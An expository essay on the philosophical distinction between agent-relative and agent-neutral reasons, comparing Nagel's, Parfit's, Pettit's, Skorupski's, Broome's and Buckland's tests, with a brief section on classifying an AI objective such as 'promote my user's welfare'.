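# Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons: the formal definitions, and how they classify AI objectives such as "promote my user's welfare"

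## Same aims and different aims: the distinction in outline

Moral philosophers sort principles of conduct by the aims those principles give people. An agent-neutral principle gives everyone the same ultimate aim, meaning something they pursue for its own sake. An agent-relative principle gives different people different aims, because it refers to the person it applies to in a way that no rewording can remove. "Agent" here means anyone who acts. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, introduced the two terms for a contrast that Thomas Nagel had drawn in 1970 under the names "objective" (for neutral) and "subjective" (for relative).

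Egoism and utilitarianism are the usual first examples. Ethical egoism is the view that each person ought to do what best serves their own welfare. (Psychological egoism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it, is the claim that each person in fact has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare.) Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, is the view that each person ought to do what produces the most total welfare, no matter whose it is. Both views apply to everyone. If Fred is an ethical egoist, he thinks that he should look after himself and that Hema should look after herself, not that everyone should look after Fred.

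This example extends one from *Agent-Neutral and Agent-Relative Consequentialism*, a page on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. In outcome A, Fred gets 10 units of welfare and Hema gets 5. In outcome B the figures swap, and in outcome C each of them gets 8. Under utilitarianism only total welfare counts. The totals are 15, 15 and 16, so Fred and Hema should both rank C first and treat A and B as a tie. Under egoism the same principle applies to both of them, that each should rank outcomes by their own welfare, but it gives them conflicting rankings. Fred should rank A first, then C, then B, and Hema should rank them the other way round.

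So a principle can hold for everyone without giving them a common aim. People often confuse universal principles with those that give a common aim, perhaps because "universal" sounds like "impartial". The opposite mistake is to think that people with a common aim must all have reason to do the same thing. A surgeon in the operating theatre and the patient's cousin three hundred miles away may share the aim that the patient live, but only the surgeon has reason to pick up the scalpel. Parfit set this kind of difference aside because it comes from people's circumstances, and counting it would make every reason trivially relative.

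### Reasons, principles and variables

In this literature, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. For example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the fact that phoning a friend would make her happy is a reason to phone her.

A principle is a general statement of what gives people reasons, or of what they must do. The phone call could fall under either of two principles. Under the first, the fact that an act would make someone happy is always a reason to do it, so a stranger who would enjoy the call as much would supply as good a reason. Under the second, the reason to call is that it would make the caller's own friend happy, and a stranger's pleasure does not count in the same way. Nobody can tell from the call alone which principle applies, so many philosophers look to the principle behind a reason before they classify it.

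Logicians state general principles with a universal quantifier, the phrase "for every". In "for every person p, p was once a child", the letter p is a variable that can stand for any person. Without the quantifier, "p was once a child" is neither true nor false until someone specifies who p is. The quantifier binds the variable, which means that every p in the statement stands for the same person. "For every person p, p must pay p's debts" therefore implies that Fred must pay Fred's debts and Hema must pay Hema's, but not that Fred must pay Hema's. Ordinary English gets the same effect from a pronoun, as in "each person must pay her own debts".

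An indexical is a word, such as "I", "my", "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking, or when, or where. Suppose that at 6:13 p.m. on January 17, 2005, MR says, "Having a beer now would make me happy." A friend could report, without using an indexical, that a beer at 6:13 p.m. on that date would make MR happy. On one respectable view of facts, they have stated the same fact.

"My" can be ambiguous because it sometimes works as an indexical and sometimes as a bound variable. When Fred tells a babysitter "look after my children", "my" refers to Fred, so the babysitter's task is to look after his children, not her own. When a preacher asks every parent in the room to resolve "I will look after my children", each parent makes a different resolution, to look after their own children.

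### Ten test rules

A definition of the distinction has to sort the clear cases correctly before we can trust it on unclear ones. Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, lists ten rules for testing definitions. He notes that philosophers who write on the subject have generally agreed that rules like the odd-numbered ones are agent-relative and rules like the even-numbered ones are agent-neutral. The last column of the table states the aim that each rule gives to one agent, Fred.

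| No. | Rule | Standard class | Aim for Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | Each agent must not kill innocent people. | Relative | Fred does not kill innocent people. |
| (2) | Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people. | Neutral | There is as little killing of innocent people as possible. |
| (3) | Each agent must care for her children. | Relative | Fred cares for Fred's children. |
| (4) | Each agent must ensure that parents care for their children. | Neutral | All parents care for their children. |
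| (5) | Each agent must maximize her own well-being. | Relative | Fred's well-being is as great as possible. |
| (6) | Each agent must maximize general well-being. | Neutral | General well-being is as great as possible. |
| (7) | Each agent must maximize the well-being of her friends. | Relative | Fred's friends fare as well as possible. |
| (8) | Each agent must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader. | Neutral | The Supreme Leader faces no disloyalty. |
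| (9) | Each agent must minimize her violations of rule (1). | Relative | Fred breaks rule (1) as seldom as possible. |
| (10) | Each agent must minimize general violations of rule (1). | Neutral | People break rule (1) as seldom as possible. |

Fred's name appears in the last column of every odd row and no even row. If Hema replaces him, only the odd rows change.

Rules (5) and (6) are roughly egoism and utilitarianism again. Suppose that Hema can prevent two killings of innocent people only by killing one innocent person herself. Rule (1) forbids her to do it and rule (2) requires it. Rule (9) is similar to rule (1), but the two conflict if Hema knows that killing one person today is the only way to keep herself from killing several next year. Rule (9) requires her to kill today because that minimizes the number of killings she commits, while rule (1) forbids it because each killing is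 wrong regardless of the total. Rule (10) counts everyone's killings, not just Hema's, and in practice it is very close to rule (2).

The list includes rule (8) because it is agent-neutral but not impartial. It serves one particular person's interests at everyone else's expense, which makes it morally objectionable. But it gives Fred and Hema the same aim, so it is agent-neutral. Naming a person in a principle does not make the principle agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the principle that God's commanding an act is a reason to do it. That principle mentions one individual, but it is agent-neutral because the individual is the same whoever is acting.

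Parfit deliberately used the word "aim" broadly enough to cover prohibitions such as rule (1). If a theory totally forbids five kinds of act, he wrote, then it gives each person the aim of never acting in those ways. This usage can still seem strained. Hammerton reports Douglas Portmore's worry that such talk is at best a metaphor, and notes that Mark Schroeder doubts whether there is any clear distinction here at all. Because of these doubts, Hammerton wants a formal definition that classifies a rule by its logical structure, without relying on intuitions about aims. Philosophers have proposed several such definitions, which differ over where in a principle or a reason to look for the reference to the agent.

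### Why the distinction matters

Most people's everyday morality contains rules like (1) and (3). *Deontological ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) contrasts that morality with "simple consequentialism", the view that people have only one duty, to bring about as much good as they can. A simple consequentialist may well agree that parental care is good. On this view, though, everyone shares the aim of promoting it, and a father ought to neglect his own daughter if that would get a larger number of other parents to look after their children. Everyday morality instead gives each parent a special duty to their own children.

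Rule (1) also departs from simple consequentialism in another way. It is a constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. Simple consequentialists accept rule (2) but see no reason for rule (1), since if killing is bad, less of it is better. On the usual account, the rules differ in their aims. Rule (1) gives Hema the aim that she not kill, and the killings she could prevent fall under other people's aims.

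Permissions are harder to classify. Most people think they may keep some of their time and money for themselves even when giving it away would do more good. The permission itself, that nobody has to maximize the good, mentions no particular agent, but its usual justification, that each person may give extra weight to their own interests, refers back to the agent.

The distinction classes egoism as agent-relative, along with a parent's devotion to a child and a refusal to kill, and classes the impartial promotion of the good as agent-neutral. Henry Sidgwick had already described a "dualism of practical reason" between self-interest and general benevolence, which now looks like a special case of the wider problem of how agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons relate. In 1970 Nagel offered a proof that every reason is agent-neutral, arguing that to deny this was a practical form of solipsism.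 Had the proof worked, it would have refuted egoism and, arguably, the special duties and constraints in the same class. Nagel gave up the argument after objections from Nicholas Sturgeon, perhaps too soon in the opinion of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Parfit used the distinction differently, to show that when everyone in a group succeeds in following a theory that gives them different aims, they can all end up with less of what each was aiming for. He starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two prisoners separately about a joint crime. If both confess, each gets 10 years. If both stay silent, each gets 2. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Suppose the prisoners' lawyers make the choice, with no way to influence each other, and each aims to do the best for his own client. A confession saves a client two years whatever the other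 lawyer does. Each lawyer therefore follows his aim by having his client confess, and both clients serve 10 years when they could have served 2.

Lawyers with a shared aim would not fall into this. Suppose each wanted the fewest years in prison in total for the two clients. The total is 20 years if both clients confess, 12 if one does and 4 if neither does, so silence is the better choice whatever the other lawyer decides. Parfit argued more generally that an agent-neutral theory cannot defeat itself in this direct way, because if people's acts together bring about the best outcome, each of them must have followed the theory successfully. He conceded that people with a common aim can still get stuck on a poor outcome when the best choice for each depends on what the others choose.

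It is unclear how much the lawyers example shows. Parfit thought that real cases with only two parties are rare, since what one does usually affects how the other behaves later, but that cases with many parties are common. He described poor fishermen with declining stocks. Each feeds his own children slightly better by not limiting his catch, but as a result all the children go hungrier. Parfit concluded that everyday morality should be revised so that in such cases people give up the priority they give to their own children, clients or fellow citizens, as long as enough others do so too. He made an exception where this would be incompatible with loving one's children.

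### "Promote my user's welfare"

Parfit lists pupils, patients, clients and "those whom we represent" among the people to whom we have special obligations. An AI system that works for a particular person may have a similar relationship with that person, and a developer could give it the objective "promote my user's welfare".

The objective "promote my user's welfare" is hard to classify. It concerns the user's welfare rather than the system's, so it is not egoistic, and it leaves out everyone else's welfare, so it is not utilitarian. Suppose that Fred and Hema each have an assistant with this objective. If "my user" means whichever person each assistant happens to serve, the objective somewhat resembles rule (7), the rule about friends. If "my user" refers to one fixed individual, as "my children" did when Fred spoke to the babysitter, it is more like rule (8). A user can presumably also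 tell the assistant to stop helping, or complain of having been let down, and nothing in either rule corresponds to that. Whether the objective is agent-relative, agent-neutral, or of some third kind that the two labels miss depends partly on what "my" refers to, and may also depend on which definition of the distinction one adopts.

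## Nagel's free-variable test and Parfit's common-aims test

Thomas Nagel's test for whether a reason is agent-relative or agent-neutral concerns the wording of the principle behind the reason, while Derek Parfit's concerns what different people end up aiming at, or having reason to do. Parfit took the two tests to be equivalent, and Nagel adopted Parfit's terms for the distinction. The tests do classify reasons the same way if every reason is a reason to promote something, but without that assumption they can give different results, even in a case as simple as the last beer at a party.

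### Nagel's formula

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel held that every reason is general. If something gives Fred a reason to act, it does so because it meets some condition, and anything else that meets the condition also gives a reason. Nagel treated the condition as a predicate, such as "will make someone happy", which may be true of one event and false of another. His formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that every reason is a predicate R such that, for any person p and any event A, p has prima facie reason to promote A if R is true of A. "Prima facie" means that the reason counts for something, though other reasons may outweigh it.

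"Promote" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary English. Doing something counts as promoting it, so Fred promotes the phoning of his friend by phoning her. An act also promotes an event if the event would not happen without it, even if the act alone is not enough, so charging the phone might count too. Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, notes that the events can be as specific as a person's drinking a beer ten seconds from now or as general as someone's being in good health. Nagel needed no second formula for reasons against things, because he could treat a reason against an event as a reason to promote its not happening.

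Nagel's test is whether p occurs free in the predicate R, meaning that nothing inside R binds it. The whole formula opens with "for any person p", which binds every p that follows, but the test applies to R alone. In "will benefit p", p is free. The predicate "will benefit someone" means "there is a person y whom it will benefit", so it contains a variable, but "there is a person y" binds that variable inside the predicate. Nagel called a reason subjective (now agent-relative) if its predicate contains a free p, and objective (now agent-neutral) if it does not.

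The phone call from the previous section can fall under either of these principles:

- For any p and A, if A will make someone happy, p has reason to promote A.
- For any p and A, if A will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote A.

Suppose that Nina is Fred's friend and a stranger to Hema, and that a phone call from Fred would make Nina happy. The event A is Fred's call to Nina. The predicate "will make someone happy" is true of A whether p is Fred or Hema, so both have reason to promote the call. Fred can do so by making it, and Hema perhaps by lending him her phone. The predicate "will make p's friend happy" is true of A if p is Fred and false if p is Hema. Under the principle about friends, then, Fred's reason is agent-relative, and Hema has no reason to lend her phone.

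Fred appears in the description of the event under both principles because he makes the call, but this does not affect the classification. As Buckland emphasizes, the test applies to the fact that supplies the reason, not to the event the reason favours. The test also classifies egoism as agent-relative, because its R, "tends to benefit p", contains a free p, and utilitarianism as agent-neutral, because its R, "tends to maximize total utility", does not.

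The test also has to apply to a theory's basic principles, not to its explanation of why they hold. Some philosophers think that a consideration gives a person a reason only because that person would want to act on it if fully informed. This explanation always mentions the person, so if the test applied to it, every reason would count as agent-relative, including a reason to relieve a stranger's pain.

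### The restatement of 1986

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel dropped the formula and called a reason agent-neutral if one can state its general form without "an essential reference to the person who has it", and agent-relative otherwise. Almost the same wording appears in his Tanner Lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, given in May 1979. The printed lectures credit the two terms to Parfit, so the terms seem to be older than *Reasons and Persons*.

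Nagel's example of a neutral reason in the lectures is that something would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world, and his example of a relative reason is that something would be in the agent's own interest. If an event is in Jones's interest and against Smith's, Jones has reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason to want it not to happen. The reason is the same in that one general principle covers both men.

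Nagel changed his terms because he changed what he meant by "objective". In the lectures a reason is objective if people can understand it from outside the viewpoint of whoever has it. Hema can understand why Fred has reason to look after himself, so agent-relative reasons can be objective too.

The phrase "essential reference" keeps trivial references to p from making a reason relative. The predicate "will make someone happy, and p is p" contains p as a free variable, so the 1970 test, read literally, would make the corresponding reason relative. But the added clause is true of everyone and makes no difference to who has a reason, so its reference to p is not essential.

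Nagel also changed his wording from reasons to promote events to reasons to "do or want" something, so that not every reason is a reason to promote. In 1970 he had already held that a person who can do nothing to bring about an event should at least desire it, but the later wording gives wanting the same standing as doing.

In his later work, Nagel also gave the distinction a more limited role, as one of three ways in which reasons vary. The other two are breadth and whether a reason depends on anyone's interests or desires. He classed "don't eat pork" as narrow, independent of interests and agent-relative, and "promote happiness" as broad, dependent on interests and agent-neutral.

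The informal wording is easier to grasp than the formula but may be less accurate. Hammerton, whose ten rules the previous section listed, reports that the wording appears to make rule (4) agent-relative, even though that rule gives everyone the same aim of ensuring that parents care for their children.

### Parfit's two tests

Parfit had one test for theories and another for reasons. The familiar test for theories is whether a theory gives all agents common aims. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, had already explained moral aims as the things we ought to try to achieve. Adams (1989) quotes Parfit's phrase that consequentialism has "one ultimate moral aim", that outcomes be as good as possible.

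The word "ultimate" matters because people who share an ultimate aim often have to pursue different things to achieve it. In an example from Hammerton's *Patient-Relativity in Morality* (2016), the Mafia credibly threaten to kill several innocent people unless Alfred kills one, while Sita, in another city, can do nothing except stop an unrelated murder. Under rule (2), to minimize the killing of innocent people, Alfred must kill the one person and Sita must stop the murder. These aims differ, but both derive from the same ultimate aim, that there be as little killing as possible. Under rule (1), even their ultimate aims differ.

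Someone might object that rule (2) also gives them different ultimate aims, since it requires Alfred to see to it that Alfred minimizes killing and Sita to see to it that Sita does. The philosophers David McNaughton and Piers Rawling replied that, even if this is a legitimate reading of rule (2), an equally good reading gives everyone the same aim. Rule (1) has no plausible reading of that kind. Hammerton therefore restates Parfit's test: a rule is neutral if and only if at least one valid interpretation of it gives all agents the same ultimate aim. This works for these two rules, but people still have to judge which interpretations are valid. Nagel's word "essential" requires a similar judgment.

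Parfit calls a person's reason agent-relative if it may fail to be a reason for others. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he explains that other people may have the reason too, but nothing guarantees that they will. Suppose that Hema and Nina become friends. The principle about friends now gives both Fred and Hema a reason to promote the call. Fred's reason is still agent-relative, because Hema shares it only thanks to a friendship that she might never have formed.

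This test needs the same allowance for circumstances that Parfit made in the case of the surgeon and the patient's cousin. So a reason is neutral in Parfit's sense if it is necessarily a reason for anyone who is causally able to promote the same end. Nagel could also include the cousin directly, as someone with reason to want the operation to succeed.

### Why the two tests agree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Parfit's test for reasons and Nagel's free-variable test give the same answer in every possible case, as long as all reasons are reasons to promote something. This is not obvious, because Parfit's test depends on who has a reason, while Nagel's depends on whether a variable occurs in a predicate. The argument has two halves, and both start from Nagel's formula, that p has reason to promote A if R is true of A.

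Suppose that Fred has a reason that is neutral by Nagel's test.

1. Fred has reason to promote A because R is true of A.
2. R contains no essential reference to the person who has the reason, so whether R is true of A does not depend on who that person is.
3. R is therefore just as true of A when Hema takes the place of p.
4. By the formula, Hema has reason to promote A if she is in a position to do so, and so does everyone else.
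5. The reason is therefore neutral by Parfit's test.

Now suppose that Fred's reason is relative by Nagel's test.

1. R contains a p that no rewording can remove.
2. There must be some possible situation in which R is true of A for one person and false for another. If R always had the same truth value for everybody, we could replace p with "someone" and nothing would change, so p would be removable after all.
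3. In such a situation the principle gives one of them a reason to promote A and gives the other none.
4. So the reason may fail to be a reason for others, and it is relative by Parfit's test.

Every reason is either neutral or relative by Nagel's test, so the two halves of the argument together cover every reason. If R does not mention the agent, it favours the same events for everyone, and a theory made up of such principles gives people common aims. Step 4 of the neutral half also assumes that nothing else about Hema's situation cancels the reason. Philosophers who reject this assumption think that a reason can be neutral even if not everyone shares it.

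### Where the argument breaks

In the neutral half, A stands for one event, Fred's phoning Nina, which Fred and Hema both have reason to promote. If a reason can simply be a reason to do something, there may be no single event that they both have reason to bring about.

Buckland discusses a case that shows the difference, which comes from a dispute between the philosophers John Broome and John Skorupski. One beer is left in the ice bucket at a party, and drinking it would benefit whoever drinks it. Here are two principles that someone might apply:

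- For any p, if drinking the last beer would benefit whoever drinks it, p has reason to drink it.
- For any p, if drinking the last beer would benefit whoever drinks it, p has reason to promote someone's drinking it.

The condition is the same in both and contains no p. If Fred and Hema have reason to promote someone's drinking the beer, they share an aim, and Hema can pursue it by handing the bottle to Fred. If each has reason to drink it, their aims conflict, because only one of them can have it. Their reason to drink the beer is neutral by the free-variable test, but a theory that required people to act on it would be relative by the common-aims test. Step 4 fails here because, although Hema has a reason if Fred has one, hers is a reason to bring about a different event.

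Parfit's two tests also give different results for the beer. Everyone at the party who can reach the bottle has reason to drink it, so each guest's reason is also a reason for others. On the most literal reading of his test for reasons, that makes it agent-neutral. His test for theories makes it agent-relative, because the guests' aims conflict. The two tests agree only if a reason always comes with an end, so that people who share the reason also share the end.

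Prohibitions raise the same difficulty. We could write rule (1) as "for any p and A, if A is the killing of an innocent person, p has reason not to do A". The condition contains no p, so the reason is neutral by the free-variable test, although rule (1) gives each person a different aim. If we change "not to do A" to "to promote A's not happening", everyone has reason to prevent killings, whoever commits them. Everyone then has the same aim, but the principle is now close to rule (2). To keep the meaning of rule (1) with the "promote" wording, the condition would have to be that A is a killing by p, and the rule would then be relative by both tests.

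So a lot depends on whether all reasons are reasons to promote things. Nagel's formula implies that if Fred has reason to phone Nina, then any suitable person who can get Fred to phone her has reason to get him to. (If the reason is relative, only people with the right connection to Nina are suitable.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is a substantial claim, which some accounts of reasons do not imply. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, rejects the picture behind it. She thinks morality is about how we should relate to one another, not what we should bring about. If she is right, the argument for equivalence covers at most some of our reasons. Even if she is wrong, the argument fits Nagel's 1970 formula better than his later definition, which also allows reasons to do things.

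### The argument that every reason is neutral

In 1970 Nagel also used the distinction to try to show that a relative reason is acceptable only if it derives from a neutral one. Adrian Piper summarizes his view in *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, as the claim that any end that is a genuine value gives everyone a reason to promote it, for one another as well as for themselves.

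Korsgaard explains the central idea through one of Nagel's cases. Suppose that I am tormenting a stranger, and someone asks how I would like it if a stranger did that to me. I would dislike it, but I would also resent it. To resent it is to think that my tormentor has a reason to stop because I don't like what he is doing. But to him I am just some person or other. If my dislike gives him a reason, it must be because it is a person's dislike, and then other people's dislikes give me reasons too.

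The more formal version concerns what it is to judge that someone has a reason. Nagel thought that when Fred judges "I have a reason to take an aspirin", he accepts a justification for taking it, which moves him to act at least to some degree. Fred can also judge impersonally that there is someone called Fred who has a headache and has a reason to take an aspirin. If the reason is purely relative, this judgment leaves him unmoved until he adds that he is Fred. But the impersonal judgment already contained the complete justification, so the justification is not what moves him. Nagel called this practical solipsism, because Fred would accept justifications in his own case in a sense in which he could not accept them in anyone else's. To avoid it, Fred has to treat every reason that anyone has as a reason for everyone to promote the same thing.

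This argument, like the argument for equivalence, needs the word "promote". If drinking the last beer would benefit Fred, the neutral counterpart of his reason is a reason for anyone to promote Fred's drinking it. Buckland shows that if we instead describe the counterpart as a reason to do the same act, Hema would have reason to drink the beer herself because Fred would benefit from drinking it. That would not be altruistic, since it would deprive Fred of the beer.

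Nicholas Sturgeon objected to the argument in *Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons* (1974), and Stephen Darwall published a criticism of it the same year. According to Buckland, Nagel gave up the claim that neutral reasons must subsume all relative ones in light of these objections.

In *Nagel's Internalism*, Piper agrees that if an impersonal judgment moves people only once they add a personal premise, the impersonal justification cannot be what moves them. But she doubts Nagel's claim that only judgments about neutral reasons can move people. Nagel needs there to be relative reasons that differ from both neutral reasons and mere desires. Otherwise practical solipsism would not be a real condition, and people could escape it just by rewording their principles.

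Someone who believes only in relative reasons can resist the conclusion more simply. He can say the same thing about Hema as about himself, namely that each of them has reason to pursue their own good. He is moved only in his own case, but he may reply that this is what it is for a reason to be relative. Nagel's later account is close to this reply. In his 1979 lectures, he says that a person who accepts an agent-relative principle is committed to wanting something only when he applies the principle to himself. Applying it to other people commits him only to a belief about what they should do or want. In 1970 Nagel would have counted that difference as a symptom of solipsism.

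Nagel withdrew the original conclusion in two stages. In a postscript to *The Possibility of Altruism*, which Korsgaard quotes, he said the argument shows only that there is a neutral reason corresponding to every relative one. The relative reason may have force of its own, so Fred could have more reason than Hema to deal with his own headache. Korsgaard thinks the book never needed the stronger claim.

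By the time of *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel had come to think that some agent-relative reasons have no neutral counterpart. He wrote that a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it even though no one else has a reason to help. He also classed as agent-relative the reasons that come from special obligations, such as those to one's children, and the reasons each person has not to lie to others or kill them. Korsgaard attributes the change partly to Bernard Williams's criticism that utilitarianism leaves people no room to be guided by their own commitments.

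Nagel still held that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, but he no longer claimed to have a proof. In the lectures he imagines a patient with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller. The patient asks how the pain of the man groaning in the next bed could give him a reason to want that man to have one. Nagel answers that the other man's pain is just as awful. He concedes that it is logically conceivable that pain gives reasons only to the person who feels it. But anyone who believed this, he says, would have to think that he had a reason to take an aspirin for his headache, but that there was no reason for him to have one.

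## Tests that look for "my" in the reason: Pettit, Skorupski, Broome and Buckland

Nagel's free-variable test works only if there is a general principle behind a reason, and some philosophers doubt that there always is one. Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy think that the same consideration can be a reason in one situation and not in another. If a phone call would please a friend, that is usually a reason to make it, but perhaps not if he would be pleased by the caller's bad luck. In 1987 Philip Pettit proposed a test that particularists can use, because it applies to the reason itself rather than any principle behind it.

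### Pettit's back-reference

In Pettit's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a reason is agent-relative if fully specifying it requires "pronominal back-reference" to the person who has it, meaning a pronoun such as "his" or "her" that refers to that person. Otherwise, the reason is agent-neutral. Pettit's examples of agent-relative reasons are that a person promised to do an act, that it is in his interest, and that it is to the advantage of his children.

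The pronoun plays the same role as the free variable in Nagel's formula, but Nagel would look for the variable in the principle about friends, which covers everybody. Pettit would look only at Fred's reason, "that it would make his friend happy", which doesn't settle what anyone else has reason to do. In a later paper, *Non consequentialism and universalizability*, Pettit again describes agent-relative considerations as ones that may involve an indexical, such as that an option would benefit "my children".

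### One fact, two sentences

A test that examines reasons directly depends on what reasons are. Michael Ridge, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the distinction, bases his main objection to Pettit on this. Suppose that reasons are facts and that there are no special indexical facts. If MR says that a beer now would make him happy, and a friend reports this using his name and the time, they state the same fact. If that fact is MR's reason to have the beer, the friend has stated the reason in full without any pronoun. We could restate every other fact with names and dates in place of pronouns, so no reason would be relative, not even an egoist's. The objection also applies if reasons are true propositions, unless some propositions are irreducibly indexical.

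Nagel's test avoids this problem because it applies to a principle. If we replace "please p" with "please MR" in "for any p and A, if A will please p, p has reason to promote A", we get a different principle, on which everyone has reason to please MR.

Ridge mentions two views of reasons on which Pettit's test would still work. On the first, some facts are irreducibly indexical, so the fact that MR expresses with "me" is not the fact that his friend reports. On the second, a reason is a fact together with a mode of presentation, a particular way of grasping the fact.

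A story that the philosopher John Perry told in 1979 gives some support to both views. Perry was following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realized he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he thought "I am making a mess". Perry called the word "I" an essential indexical, because no name or description in its place would explain why he stopped, since he might not have known that it applied to him.

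Perry's story gives little support to the idea that there are irreducibly indexical facts. Only his way of thinking about the mess changed, and he rejected the idea of propositions that only one person can grasp. If there were such facts, it would also be hard to see how a friend who tells MR "it would please you" could be telling him his reason.

Modes of presentation fit the story better, but they have two problems of their own. First, if the way Fred grasps a fact is part of his reason, then he seems to lack a father's reason to save a drowning girl when he doesn't recognize her as his daughter. It is more natural to think that he has the reason but doesn't know it. Second, people also need the word "I" to act on neutral reasons. Hema cannot act on the fact that someone is drowning until she thinks "I can reach her".

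Rønnow-Rasmussen (2008) discusses Pettit's answer to the second problem in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*. When people deliberate, they start from a major premise, which states the general consideration, and use a minor premise to apply it to their own situation. Pettit held that with a neutral reason, the agent comes into the minor premise only. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that the same seems true of relative reasons if the major premise is universal. Fred can start from "people should help their own children", which mentions nobody in particular, and then add "that girl is my child".

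John Skorupski's later version of the test deals with both problems more neatly. As Buckland quotes it, a reason is relative if and only if a person has to grasp the fact as one about himself, or about the present, to grasp it as a reason for him. In Skorupski's example, he has promised to send Mira a book, and he cannot see this as a reason to send it unless he knows that the promise is his. But if a charity will use any contribution effectively for famine relief, he can see the reason to contribute without thinking of himself in any special way. In this version, the indexical is needed to recognize the reason but is not part of it, so Fred has his reason to save his daughter before he recognizes her.

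### The trouble with rule (4)

Rule (4) requires each agent to ensure that parents care for their children. It is neutral because it gives Fred and Hema the same aim, but Hammerton reports that both Pettit's test and Nagel's 1986 wording appear to classify it as relative. He credits the point to David McNaughton and Piers Rawling.

The mistake is understandable. Suppose Fred asks what reason rule (4) gives him to look after his daughter, Pia. The natural answer is "that she is his child". The "his" seems essential, because if Fred looked after a neighbour's child instead, no parent would be caring for their own child. Pettit himself also gave "that it is to the advantage of his children" as an example of a relative reason.

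Pettit could reply that this answer does not fully specify the reason. In full, it is that Fred's looking after Pia would be a case of a parent's caring for their own child. Here "their" refers to the parent, whoever that is, not to Fred as the person who has the reason. Hema has the same reason to help Fred look after Pia. The correct answer is clear on Nagel's 1970 formula, because the predicate "is a parent's caring for their own child" contains no free p. The later definitions, however, give no procedure for finding the full or general form of a reason. Rønnow-Rasmussen remarks that it is a matter of interpretation when a statement is "fully specified". McNaughton and Rawling's own test, a response to cases like this, checks whether the back-reference reaches outside the state of affairs that the rule requires people to ensure.

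### Skorupski and Broome on doing and promoting

Skorupski developed his original test in *Agent-Neutrality, Consequentialism, Utilitarianism … A Terminological Note* (1995), where he objected to the habit of treating consequentialism as neutral by definition and deontological ethics as relative. Like Nagel, he looked for a free variable in a predicate, but he wrote his schema for reasons to do acts instead of reasons to promote events. In his schema, if the predicate is true of an act open to a person, that person has reason to do it.

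Broome (1995), in *Skorupski on agent-neutrality*, argued that Skorupski's test makes too many reasons neutral. The predicate "gives an expected benefit to an agent who does it" contains no free variable, so the test counts the reason as neutral, but Broome took it to be an egoist's reason. The principle that people should keep their promises also comes out neutral if we write it as "if an act is the keeping of a promise, p has reason to do it". Yet when Hema has made a promise, this principle gives a reason only to her, whereas the principle that people should maximize promise-keeping also gives Fred a reason to help see that her promise is kept.

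Broome also had a more general argument. If R contains no free variable, we can rearrange Nagel's formula to read "for any event A, if R is true of A, everyone has reason to promote A". Skorupski's schema covers only acts that are open to the person, so it becomes "everyone who can do A has reason to do it". How many people that covers depends on how we count acts. If Fred's singing and Hema's singing are different acts, only one person can do each of them, and nobody shares a reason to do anything. If they count as one act, singing, many people can do it, and people can share a reason while having conflicting aims, as with the last beer at the party or, in Broome's own example, a single chocolate on a table.

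Skorupski replied in *Neutral versus Relative* by raising the same objection against Nagel. According to Buckland, he pointed out that the predicate "promoting it would benefit an agent who promotes it" has no free variable either, so Nagel would have to call that reason neutral, although it looks just as egoistic as Broome's. Skorupski added that he did not know what it meant to promote an action.

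He also thought that Broome's predicate was ambiguous. "An agent who does it" could mean some agent or other. Fred would then have reason to eat the chocolate because Hema would benefit from eating it, which might be spiteful but is not egoistic. Buckland compares this to someone eating the last slice of cake, which he doesn't even like, to annoy his younger sister. The phrase could also mean any agent at all. An egoist can accept the reason on this reading, but only because it implies that he would benefit himself. Skorupski notes that utilitarians can accept it too, as one fundamental reason among others, without first asking whether they would be the ones to benefit.

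This answers Broome's charge that the test makes an egoist's reason neutral, but not his point about conflicting aims, since the people at the table still compete for the chocolate however they read the predicate. Broome followed Parfit in thinking that a neutral reason has to give people a shared aim. Skorupski thought a reason was neutral if we could state it without referring to the person who has it. Neither could settle that disagreement by analysing the predicate.

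Buckland thinks that each side is right about some neutral reasons. A utilitarian's reason to give to charity is neutral from the start, and we can state it as a reason to do something. We need the word "promote" only for the neutral counterparts in Nagel's argument for altruism. Buckland prefers Skorupski's formulation overall, because it treats both relative and neutral reasons as reasons to do something.

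### Buckland's object of concern

Buckland finds that Skorupski first classed the reasons not to lie and not to break promises as neutral and later classed both as relative. Skorupski changed his mind about lying because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so a person has to know something about himself, namely what he believes, to know that he would be lying. Buckland replies that he can know it would be wrong to lie to his girlfriend about where he was on Friday without believing any particular thing to be false.

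Buckland himself proposes that a reason is relative only if it involves an indexical relation between an agent and an object of moral concern, such as the agent's child. To check this, he removes the reference to the agent and asks whether the reason still makes sense as the same reason.

| Fact that gives x a reason | Without the reference to x | Buckland's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| y is x's child (care for y) | y is a child | Relative |
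| y is x's promise (keep it) | y is a promise | Relative |
| y is x's ambition (pursue it) | y is an ambition | Relative |
| The act is x's lie (don't tell it) | The act is a lie | Neutral |
| The act is x's killing of an innocent person (don't do it) | The act is the killing of an innocent person | Neutral |
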